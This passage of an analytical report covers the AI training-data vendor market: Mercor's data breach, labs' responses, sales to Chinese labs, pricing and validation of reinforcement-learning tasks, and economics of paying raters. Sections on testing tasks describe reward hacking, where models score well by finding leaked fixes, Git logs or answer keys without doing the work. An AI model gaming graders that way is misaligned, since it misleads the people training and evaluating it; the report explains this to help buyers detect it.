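A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, reported that Mercor was the first victim to confirm publicly that it was affected. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" involved, had acted promptly to contain the incident, and had outside specialists investigating. Its spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about the data Lapsus$ claimed to have, according to Smalley in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

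The hackers listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The Next Web reports that the data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor required contractors to supply identity documents and sit a recorded interview before they could work, so they bore much of the risk from its vetting.

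Labs worried more about their training methods. According to The Next Web, the client material at risk was the criteria for selecting data, the instructions for labelling it and the strategies for training on it. No one has confirmed whether the hackers obtained any of this. The three categories the hackers listed account for nearly all of the four terabytes, so any client material would probably be in the source code or the database. But instructions take up very little space, and a few megabytes could describe a lab's plans for a year.

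### How the labs responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. It made no public statement at first, but a spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its projects. Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal, and Google was reportedly assessing how much the breach had exposed.

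Meta had still not resumed the work in July 2026, according to 茄子. The headline on Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, presents Meta as a lost customer. When Mercor named its top customers to potential investors that summer, it included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not Meta. Foody's announcement in November does not mention Meta either. Neither company is known to have announced an end to the pause.

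The labs may have reacted differently because they had different alternatives. Meta had reportedly already promised to buy from Scale, so it could move work there relatively easily. OpenAI had already dropped Scale and Surge, so dropping Mercor too would have left it with fewer large vendors of experts. A lab's response to a breach is therefore an imperfect measure of how serious the lab thinks the breach is.

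Mercor kept growing without Meta. Its annualized revenue more than doubled between the end of 2025 and June 2026, which suggests that other labs' orders more than replaced whatever Meta had been spending. Appen suffered far more when Google left because its other customers were already spending less. Having several labs as customers protects a vendor when one leaves for its own reasons, but protects it less if a breach frightens them all or they all decide they need fewer experts.

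Labs also increase their risk of a breach when they spread orders across vendors to get lower prices. If each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year (an invented figure), a lab that uses five vendors has an almost 10% chance of being affected by at least one. Each breach would reveal less, since each vendor holds only part of the lab's work. But to get the price competition without the added risk, the lab has to inspect the security of all five.

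Contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions by late April, Bindley reports. Some objected to how Mercor monitored their computers as well as to the breach. Mercor said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws.

### What Scale's lawsuit says about winning clients

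Employees who leave a vendor can also take labs' information with them. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor for misappropriating trade secrets. Kim reports that Scale alleges one of its former employees downloaded confidential documents about customer strategy before joining Mercor. According to The Verge, Scale claims that Mercor poached an employee who took clients along. These allegations come from a competitor, and Scale had lost several large customers that summer for reasons unrelated to the employee.

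Even so, the suit suggests what Scale considers valuable in its dealings with labs. Scale complains about documents on what customers want and how to sell to them, rather than about a method for checking data. That fits the way labs buy, one project at a time. A salesperson who knows what a lab's researchers plan to order can prepare a team and an offer before competitors hear of it.

A vendor that wins orders this way has good reason to spend money on hiring its competitors' account managers. A hire may bring in an order within weeks, while better data checking helps the vendor only if the lab notices the improvement. The hire can also benefit the lab, if the new vendor understands its needs better. But a document describing a lab's strategy also records its unreleased plans, and the lab can't control where the vendor's employee goes next.

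### Selling to other companies

Mercor wants to depend less on labs. Its fundraising material lists three financial firms as customers: Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi. It has opened offices in New York and London to be closer to companies and labs there. It also bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents.

Foody argues that companies will take a free, open model and train it further for their own work. A general model may know how accountants usually close a company's books, but not how a particular company does it. Mercor offers to write tests based on the company's real procedures, measure how models perform on them and supply data to fix the failures. Mercor reported that training an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists raised its first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16% to 27%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports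 Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

A company may judge this work better than a lab can. A bank's staff can check whether a rubric for approving loans matches the bank's rules, while an AI researcher may know nothing about lending. But many companies have never trained a model and cannot tell whether a disappointing result comes from bad data or bad training. They also place smaller orders than labs, so they have less power to demand a discount. That may be one reason Mercor expects its margin to rise as it sells more to companies.

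Labs have reason to be wary of this expansion, because a lab that pays Mercor to find where its models fail may not want those lessons to improve an open model that competes with its own. Foody presents it as an advantage that labs and companies use the same experts and testing methods, writing that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He says labs benefit because companies provide the clearest view of valuable work.

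### Chinese labs

US data-labelling firms also sell to Chinese AI developers. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with them. According to EconoTimes and the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got that figure from two entrepreneurs in the business, who had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore a second-hand estimate from people who might benefit if the market looked large.

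Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs and has hired a manager for the region. That share was less than $12.3 million, since Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million. Chinese business can matter more to a smaller vendor such as AfterQuery, which has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

In November, the publication ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, to work for Chinese labs, though the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. It reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement learning environments for software engineering. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee but did not identify the product. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments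 to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major part in improving two of the labs' models.

These sales worry some observers because a ready-made dataset can save a lab much of the time it would spend testing approaches. Forbes reported that Tencent had prepared a request covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or criminal uses, but did not show that any of the reported sales were in those fields.

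Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to two unnamed people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The Chinese market is too small to replace sales to American labs. The Verge put labs' spending on data at more than $10 billion in 2025, mostly by about five companies, and the estimate for China is 5% of that total. Selling to Chinese developers would also risk offending the American labs, which compete with them and supply far more of Mercor's revenue.

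### The forecast for 2030

Mercor told investors that startups and large companies would together bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028, and that model companies would supply less than a third of revenue by 2030. At the pace of the first half of 2026, model companies were paying Mercor about $1.12 billion a year and all other customers about $110 million. If model companies' spending stayed the same, other customers would have to spend more than $2.2 billion a year for the 2030 forecast to come true, about 20 times as much. Their spending would need to more than double every year for four years. If model companies doubled their spending, other customers' spending would have to grow 40-fold.

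Investors nevertheless valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its valuation a year earlier. Mercor had first planned to raise $500 million and close the round in July, according to *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026). It eventually announced a $750 million round from investors including Nvidia, Salesforce and General Catalyst. Part of the round let employees sell shares, so not all of the money will go into the business.

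At a 33% margin, Mercor would keep about $1 billion of the $3 billion that Sacra estimates as its annual rate of gross revenue. The valuation is 20 times that $1 billion, though less than seven times gross revenue, which looks modest for a company growing so quickly. Investors had valued Scale at more than 25 times its expected gross profit in 2024, a year before several of its largest customers left.

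The labs' share would also fall below a third if labs cut their spending by 95% while other customers' spending stayed at $110 million a year. Foody has compared Mercor's reliance on a few customers to that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers. But a lab that stops buying from Mercor can sign up many of the same experts through another vendor, whereas it would have to find different chips if it stopped buying Nvidia's.

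## Sellers of training tasks and environments

Labs increasingly buy exercises instead of comparisons or written answers. A model can attempt an exercise hundreds of times while software scores each attempt, whereas a comparison or written answer provides one example of human judgment. Mercor, Surge, Invisible and several dozen small specialists sell these exercises, some of which cost thousands of dollars each.

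### What the lab receives

A task starts with a prompt, such as an instruction to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates. The model then works in an environment, which in this case could be a copy of Airbnb. A short program can grade the model's answer by comparing it with the correct one. If the task is to write a legal memo, a second model may grade the memo using a rubric that a lawyer wrote.

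A copy of a program such as Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one, according to Barber and Denain. Chakra, itself a seller, argues that a replica of the delivery site DoorDash is worthless to a lab without realistic data and tasks worth practising. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many sellers use AI to throw together buggy websites, which are useless for training.

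### One legal task, from idea to delivery

In a Sequoia Capital talk to startups, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained how his company makes a legal task. A lawyer from a large firm writes a scenario based on a real project, then outlines the messages, emails and files that someone on the project would have had. AI models help write these documents, and Mercor loads them into copies of Google's office software.

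The prompt comes next. In Foody's example, the model has to work out an oil tanker company's maximum liability under a petroleum law, using whatever is relevant in the files.

The lawyer also writes the rubric. For example, it might give three points for finding the right liability limit, three for applying an exception mentioned in an email, and two for the correct total. A model could get the first three points by listing every limit in the law, so a careful writer would deduct points from an answer that doesn't choose one.

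Mercor then has the model that the customer wants to improve attempt the task ten times. Software and human reviewers check whether the rubric's scores make sense. Ideally, the scores rank the attempts as an expert would. Ten attempts form 45 pairs, so if the rubric and an expert put 40 of them in the same order, they agree 89% of the time. The lawyer uses the other five pairs to work out which criteria to rewrite before the task goes to the lab.

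### Prices and contract sizes

No filing or leaked contract shows what labs pay for tasks. The best figures come from the unnamed builders and buyers Barber and Denain interviewed, and from Foody's description of his own company's prices.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain, early 2026 |
| Exceptionally complex coding task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
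| Task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital, later in 2026 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, from one interviewee |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simpler $20,000 website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, which implies a bill of at least $4 million.

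Mercor makes most of its money by billing for hours, according to Kim's investor profile, but Foody now says that pricing per task is the most common arrangement and hourly work is a small part of the business. He still estimates costs from hours. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, and Mercor adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. At his example price of $2,000, Mercor would keep 25%.

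Foody also said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such order would cost $100 million, about what Mercor received from all its customers in an average month in the first half of 2026. So either orders of that size must be rare, or their tasks must usually cost much less than $2,000.

Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expects labs' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. Even if Anthropic spent $90 million and that grew fivefold, the total would be $450 million. Wing VC counted vendors that focus on coding and computer use, so it may have missed orders from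 general vendors such as Mercor. Anthropic also may not spend as much as it discussed.

### The case for expensive tasks

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that sells coding tasks, argue that labs should pay more for each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much computing a lab spends on a task. They assume that a model writes 500,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt, that a million tokens cost $15, and that the model makes 64 attempts:

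500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 in total on computing. Saving a few hundred dollars by buying a worse task would make little sense if that task wasted most of the computing.

The $15 is the price customers paid to use xAI's model Grok 4, which presumably cost less to run. Erdil and colleagues reply that a lab training its model gives up the chance to sell the same computing at that price. Mercor's own figure was lower. It spent about $500,000 on computing to train GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks, or about $278 per task for one run.

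Quality is therefore worth paying for, but a lab still has to check that the higher price buys it. Cheap tasks can also be useful. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel.

### What exclusivity costs

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. This is roughly what a seller would ask if it expected to sell the same product to four or five labs. If the ordinary price is $1,000 and only two labs are likely to buy, an exclusive sale at $4,000 earns the seller twice as much as selling to both.

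Mercor assigns separate teams to customers that want their own data, and Foody says it has also invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made datasets that it sells to several buyers. Newer, smaller labs tend to choose the ready-made data. Anthropic is the lab best known for seeking exclusive rights when it finds a new kind of environment, according to *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a post by seanzcai, who offers to evaluate vendors' data.

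An exclusive contract is hard to enforce unless it defines how different the seller's other products have to be. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk found vendors may adapt or reuse environments. A seller could change the names and numbers in a legal task and offer it to a competing lab. The competitor's model would learn much the same skill, and the first lab would be unlikely to find out.

Exclusivity also becomes less valuable as models improve. A lab could pay less for six months of exclusive use and let the seller offer the tasks to others afterwards. By then the lab's own model might solve them easily, while labs with weaker models could still train on them.

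### Specialists, large vendors and the Deeptune purchase

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, including Habitat, Fleet, Vmax, Preference Model, Bespoke Labs and Veris. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so losing one lab could put them out of business. Anthropic was often their first customer and sometimes advised them on building the environments. Anthropic also requires vendors in most fields to use particular software frameworks, which presumably makes vendors easier to replace.

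Large data vendors have an advantage when a lab needs many tasks quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. These vendors have been less well equipped to build the software that the tasks run in.

Mercor announced its purchase of the startup Deeptune on 9 July 2026. Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to Salesforce, and Mercor was already buying from it, according to *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026). Mercor's experts write the tasks and grading criteria, and Deeptune supplies the applications the model has to use. After the purchase, Mercor could sell a lab the complete product without paying another company for part of it.

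The purchase could also help Mercor reach the higher margins it forecasts, because Mercor can reuse a copy of Salesforce for many tasks and customers at little extra cost.

Mercor and Deeptune did not disclose the price of the acquisition. SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) reports that Deeptune had raised $43 million in March in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Foody, who heads Mercor, put his own money into that round. He told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that a later acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation".

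Mercor had already bought Sepal AI, which made training data, benchmarks and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Mercor's law firm, Orrick. If large vendors keep buying specialists, labs will have fewer independent suppliers competing on price.

### How labs test a task

A task must be solvable. If the model fails every time, the task may be very hard or it may be impossible, perhaps because the seller left out a necessary file. The seller can find out which by having a second expert try the task without seeing the answer, which builders call a blind solve.

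Coding tasks are cheaper to check. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that turns developers' code changes on GitHub into tasks. Its software runs the developers' tests on the old code, where at least one must fail, then applies the developers' fix and runs the tests again. Every test that failed must now pass, and no other test may break. Of about 450,000 changes, 21,336 (fewer than 5%) became tasks.

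The grader must also resist reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees called this the most important quality criterion. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the code that the seller forgot to remove. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of changes to the code. The paper does not say whether Xiaomi or a vendor built them.

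A leak like this can harm the model as well as waste money, because training reinforces whatever earned the score. Auriel, who has spent years building commercial models, warns vendors in the newsletter Latent Space that broken environments make models worse. One complaint there is that vendors don't read the transcripts of models' attempts, where cheating would show.

Finally, the model should succeed sometimes but not always. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. In a simplified version, each attempt counts towards training by

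its score − the average score of all attempts

If two of 64 attempts succeed and a success scores 1, the average is about 0.03. Training then strongly favours the two successful attempts (0.97 above the average) and slightly discourages the others (0.03 below it). If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a lab may discard the task and move on to harder ones. Foody looks for tasks that the model fails on the first attempt but solves once or twice in 16. A lab may also want a few tasks that its model cannot yet solve, because they can become useful later in training.

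### Passing the test without real difficulty

Suppose a lab accepts a task if its model solves it in one to seven of ten attempts. A seller submits a bookkeeping task that asks for a company's travel spending in March. The model gets it right every time, so the lab sends it back as too easy. The table shows four ways the seller could change the task, each of which lowers the score to four out of ten.

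| Change to the task | What happens | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| A policy file says that refunds paid in April count against March trips | The model finds and applies the rule in four attempts | To check the files for rules that affect the answer |
| The answer key leaves out taxis, but the prompt and files never mention this | The model happens to leave out taxis in four attempts | To guess the writer's habits |
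| The grader accepts "4310" but rejects "$4,310" | The model is always right but uses the accepted format four times | To leave out the dollar sign and comma |
| The seller removes a necessary file but leaves the answer key where the model can open it | The model finds and copies the key in four attempts | To look for answer keys |

Only the policy file adds real difficulty, but the lab cannot tell that from the score. The other three changes are also cheaper. If the seller is paid $2,000 and has already spent $1,500 on the expert's time, five more hours to write and test a realistic policy would turn a $500 profit into a $250 loss. Making the wording vaguer might take 15 minutes and leave a profit of $462.50.

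The seller doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. An expert who hears only that a task is too easy may keep changing it until the model fails, without asking why it failed. The retail specialist at Mercor who asked chatbots to make questions harder faced this kind of pressure.

seanzcai describes a deliberate version, in which a vendor that sells data for its own test makes the test harder once models do well, so that there still seems to be room for improvement. This works best when the lab's researchers don't know the field. "Difficulty, in isolation, is cheap," the post says, and what buyers want is a task on which more training will produce progress.

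The result of ten attempts also depends heavily on luck. A model that solves a task 80% of the time will succeed at most seven times in about 32% of tests, so a seller who can submit an unchanged task three times has a 69% chance of getting it accepted. If a model solves a useful task 2% of the time, it will fail all ten attempts in 82% of tests. A lab can reduce both errors by running more attempts itself and not letting sellers resubmit unchanged tasks.

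Somebody has to read the attempts or solve the task to catch bad wording and faulty graders. Suppose a bad task wastes its $2,000 price and $2,400 of computing. Paying an expert $150 to read each task's transcripts for an hour is worthwhile if more than 3.4% of tasks are bad, assuming the expert always spots the fault. Solving a task blind takes ten hours and costs $1,500, so doing this for every task is worthwhile only if more than 34% are bad. The lab could instead have a random tenth of each batch solved blind and return the whole batch if too many tasks fail.

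### How this differs from buying labels

Meta bought about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Mercor used only 1,800 tasks to train GLM 4.7, and the model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor measured this gain on its own test, but Foody said the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times the cost of the computing.

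Higher prices make closer inspection worthwhile. A lab would not pay an expert $150 to check a comparison that cost $30, but it might do so for a $2,000 task. The seller also loses more from each rejection, which should encourage care. As with labels, though, the seller earns most by passing the lab's tests as cheaply as possible.

Inspection could become harder as tasks get longer. Foody expects labs to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, one blind solve of a 100-hour task would cost $15,000.

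Tasks also lose value as models improve, unlike simple labels. A correct label on a picture of a stop sign stays correct, but a task is useful only to a model that sometimes fails it. If the lab trains a better model before the tasks arrive, tasks that the vendor tested on an older one may be too easy. The contract should therefore state which model the lab will use to decide whether to accept the tasks. Otherwise the vendor could lose its fee for good work because the lab made progress, or the lab could have to pay for tasks it no longer needs.

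Tasks are useful only for a short time, so vendors that deliver quickly have an advantage and get repeat orders. Ready-made datasets are a risky investment because unsold tasks become less useful with every new model. Copies of software stay useful longer because the vendor can write new tasks for them. Invisible Technologies advertises environments that customers can make more complex and constrained as models improve, without rebuilding them.

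### What automatic grading leaves to people

Some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in certain areas, according to 茄子. Once a lab has a working grader, it can score any number of attempts without asking a person to judge each one. Mercor replies that human experts remain irreplaceable in complex fields such as law.

Mercor profits from that view, but Foody gave a specific reason for it. He said a model such as Anthropic's Fable cannot reliably write criteria for its own mistakes and might get half of them wrong. Training on such a rubric would reward errors as well as good work. A stronger model can write tasks for a weaker one, but that doesn't help a lab whose model is already among the best.

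People matter less where software can check the result. Mathematics problems can have a single correct answer, and in cybersecurity one model can attack a system while another defends it. SWE-rebench grades coding tasks with tests that developers had already written. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests even though some are better designed than others.

Models may take over more of the writing. Kourabi and Patel see significant promise in rubrics that models produce from reliable sources, although labs were still mainly buying human-made data in January 2026. Experts already use AI to draft documents and examine failed attempts. This saves time, but if an expert accepts the AI's criteria without checking them, the lab pays for human judgment it doesn't get.

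Automatic grading greatly reduces the number of human judgments per attempt, but gives each judgment more influence. A rubric used on 64 attempts in each of five training runs determines 320 scores. Mercor sometimes checks its graders against people's preferences between attempts, so labs that buy tasks may still need raters to compare answers.

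## What theory, experiments and field studies say about pay and targets

Vendors publish almost nothing about how their pay rules affect the data. But economists have long studied contracts in which one side cannot see how hard the other works, and researchers have run experiments on people doing small online tasks much like those raters do. Their results help explain when a target makes raters more careful and when it only shifts their attention to different parts of the work.

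### Paying for care that the buyer cannot see

Liu and colleagues apply the standard economic model of this problem to preference data. A company offers a rater a payment rule, and the rater responds by choosing θ, the probability of judging an item carefully rather than flipping a coin. The company cannot see θ, so it checks n items and pays according to the results.

The rater chooses θ to maximise the average value of

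G(pay) − E(θ)

where G is the satisfaction that money brings and E is the cost of the effort. The company wants to maximise μ(θ) − pay, where μ is the value of the data, and it has to offer at least as good a deal as the rater's other options. If it could see θ, it would choose the level it wanted and pay just enough to cover the effort. Liu and colleagues measure other contracts against this ideal.

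Real contracts fall short of the ideal because checking involves luck. A careful rater can do badly on an unlucky sample, and most people prefer steady pay to the same average pay with large swings, so the company has to pay extra for the risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, the company could reach the ideal by checking a single item and offering a large enough reward for it. That contract might suit a vendor with many customers, but it would not suit a rater who needs the money for rent.

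### A bonus or a sliding scale

The company could pay a base amount plus a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark. It could also use a sliding scale, on which pay rises steadily with the share of checked items that the rater gets right. Liu and colleagues prove how quickly each contract approaches the ideal as the company checks more items:

- With a bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(I × n × log n).
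- With a sliding scale, it shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ (I × n).

Here I is the amount of information one check gives about θ. No contract approaches the ideal at a faster rate than the sliding scale. If the formulas held exactly, a company that checks 20 items would need 200 checks to cut its shortfall to a tenth with the sliding scale, and about 880 with the bonus. But the formulas describe a trend over large numbers of checks and leave out constants, so a bonus could work better when the company checks only a few items.

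The bonus does worse than a sliding scale because raters adapt to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, explain that a rater comfortably above the pass mark can relax a little and still almost certainly pass. As the test becomes more precise, the rater does best by aiming closer to the pass mark, where luck again affects the result. A sliding scale, by contrast, rewards extra care at every level.

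Frick and colleagues found in an earlier paper that a bonus approaches the ideal extremely fast if people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, because the test then only has to distinguish those levels. Raters can always be slightly less careful, so the slower rate is more realistic for them.

### Clear questions and contested ones

How much a check reveals depends on the question. Suppose careful raters answer a certain kind of golden question correctly 95% of the time. A rater's chance of answering correctly is then

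0.95θ + 0.5(1 − θ)

This probability is 95% for a rater who is always careful (θ = 1) and 77% for one who guesses on two items in five (θ = 0.6). If the company asks 20 such questions and sets the pass mark at 17, the careful rater has a 98% chance of passing and the careless one has a 29% chance. With 38 questions and a pass mark of 34, the careful rater would fail less than 5% of the time and the careless one would pass less than 5% of the time.

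Now suppose that careful raters split 60 to 40 over which of two replies is better. The always-careful rater sides with the majority 60% of the time, and the careless one 56% of the time. Because the gap is so small, the company would need to check about 1,650 items to tell them apart as reliably as before.

Liu and colleagues write the chance of a match as (1 + cθ) ÷ 2, where c measures how strongly careful judgment predicts the answer that the company uses for checking. The information from one check is then

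I = c² ÷ (1 − c²θ²)

The table applies this to the two examples and to a third, in which the company compares the rater with one careful expert instead of the majority. The last column assumes a sliding scale and a rater with θ near 0.8.

| Answer used for checking | c | Match if θ = 1 | Match if θ = 0.6 | Checks needed for the same shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer to a golden question | 0.9 | 95% | 77% | 1 |
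| Majority view, on a 60–40 pair | 0.2 | 60% | 56% | About 40 |
| One careful expert, on a 60–40 pair | 0.04 | 52% | 51% | About 1,050 |

Real preference data mix clear and contested pairs. Liu and colleagues studied four public datasets and found that three would require 100 to 500 checks per rater, while the fourth, in which most pairs were clear, would require far fewer. The estimate of 100 to 500 is optimistic because it assumes a test that makes the best possible use of the true split of opinion on every pair. Even so, an expert would have to repeat up to half the work of a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford so many expert judgments could have the experts do the rating instead.

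Luck also makes rewards for contested judgments unattractive to raters. Suppose a rater needs an extra $10 per batch to make careful judging worth the effort compared with guessing (an invented figure), and the company checks 20 items. On golden questions, a sliding scale that provides the $10 makes a careful rater's pay vary by about $1 from batch to batch through luck. If the company instead checks against the majority on 60–40 pairs, pay has to rise much more steeply with the score, and it varies by about $11 through luck, which is more than the reward for being careful.

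Scoring raters' answers to contested questions can therefore do little to encourage care on them. The cheaper option for a company is to score golden questions and hope that raters who answer those carefully are careful with everything else.

### An experiment with golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. They find candidates by selecting the items on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded one for more than 90% of the items in its most confident tenth. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions, since raters can learn to recognise a small set. A reward model can be confidently wrong, so a person should review the questions before they affect anyone's pay.

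The researchers then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. For each of nine items, participants picked the safer of two replies. Two of the items were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 participants, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular reply.

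| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven items, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven items, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question separated more accurate participants from less accurate ones. The ordinary-looking questions separated them better, but with 45 people in each group, that advantage could easily be due to chance. Two golden questions are also a weak test, because a rater with θ = 0.6 would get both right 59% of the time if the earlier figures applied.

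The experiment doesn't show that golden questions made anyone more careful, because there was no comparison group without the bonus. The other seven items also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who pass golden questions take care with questions whose answers are contested.

### What higher pay and bonuses do

Mason and Watts (2009) compared levels of pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. People paid at higher rates did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay did not feel generous. The method of calculating pay mattered more than the amount. People did better work for less money when they had to complete a set amount of work to earn anything than when they earned a piece rate.

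Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found on the same marketplace that higher pay can improve quality. They asked 1,000 people to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some people also received an extra dollar regardless of their results, while others got it only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people who received no extra money. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, the average cost per person was $0.97, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one. Each extra mistake found therefore cost about 36 cents with the condition and 77 cents without it.

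Ho and colleagues think the two studies differ because of what workers believed they had to do to get paid. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject work and pay nothing. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Workers without this promise had apparently been working harder in case the researchers rejected their work, and a larger payment gave them more to lose. In the earlier study, the instructions may already have made clear how much work was enough.

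The pass mark and the size of the bonus also mattered. Pass marks of 25% and 75% of the errors others found gave similar improvements, though the evidence for 25% was weaker. A pass mark of 100% gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. A bonus of 5 cents, or 10% of base pay, had little or no effect, but larger ones helped. Sama's commission raised an agent's hourly pay by about 9% at most, so it was probably too small to have had much effect. But a few minutes of proofreading may be a poor guide to how people respond in a full-time job.

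Bonuses helped people spot small differences between pictures, but had no clear effect on how well they transcribed handwriting or recordings of speakers with strong accents. People without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words in the recordings right, so they had plenty of room to improve. But those who spent longer did no better, which suggests that they could not understand the accents however hard they tried. In the proofreading task, by contrast, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found.

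Ho and colleagues therefore advise buyers to run a pilot at fixed pay and see whether people who take longer do better work. If they don't, a bonus for quality is probably a waste of money. A lab buying expert answers could use a pilot like this to learn whether it needs to pay raters differently or find raters who know more.

A payment rule can also encourage people to hurry. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with people paid under several schemes on a difficult real-world task, and found that a buyer can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. A lab that pays per unit and has a weak acceptance test makes the same trade, whether or not it intends to.

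### Rewarding only part of a job

The proofreading experiment had an unusually good measure of quality, because the researchers knew where all the mistakes were. Most jobs have parts that are harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows what happens when pay depends only on the parts an employer can measure.

In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the effort required depends on the total. With one measured task, the combined benefit to employer and worker is

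B − C − ½ × r × a² × s²

where B is the value of all the work and C is the cost of the worker's effort. The last term is the cost of risk. It depends on how much the worker dislikes risk (r), how strongly pay depends on the measured result (a), and how much luck affects that result (s², its variance). A stronger incentive encourages more effort on the measured task, but it also makes pay riskier and draws attention away from everything else.

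Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a teacher whose pay depends on test results may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. They also note that piece rates can lead factory workers to produce more but at lower quality. The harder it is to measure the neglected work, the weaker the incentives for the measured work should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best even when the employer can measure one part of the job well, provided people do reasonable work without a bonus.

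Golden questions can cause a similar problem in rating. They reward care on questions with clear answers, so a rater with limited time may read those carefully and rush the contested ones, which are hard to score. The problem gets worse when time is short, as it was for Google's raters. Software tests and rubrics for training tasks are also partial measures, because they reward only what the author remembered to include.

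Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also suggests a solution, which is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives in the first. A vendor could pay one group of raters for accuracy on clear labels, and pay another a fixed hourly rate to judge tone, humour or political balance. The second group would have no bonus to chase, but the vendor would need to choose these raters well and give them enough time.

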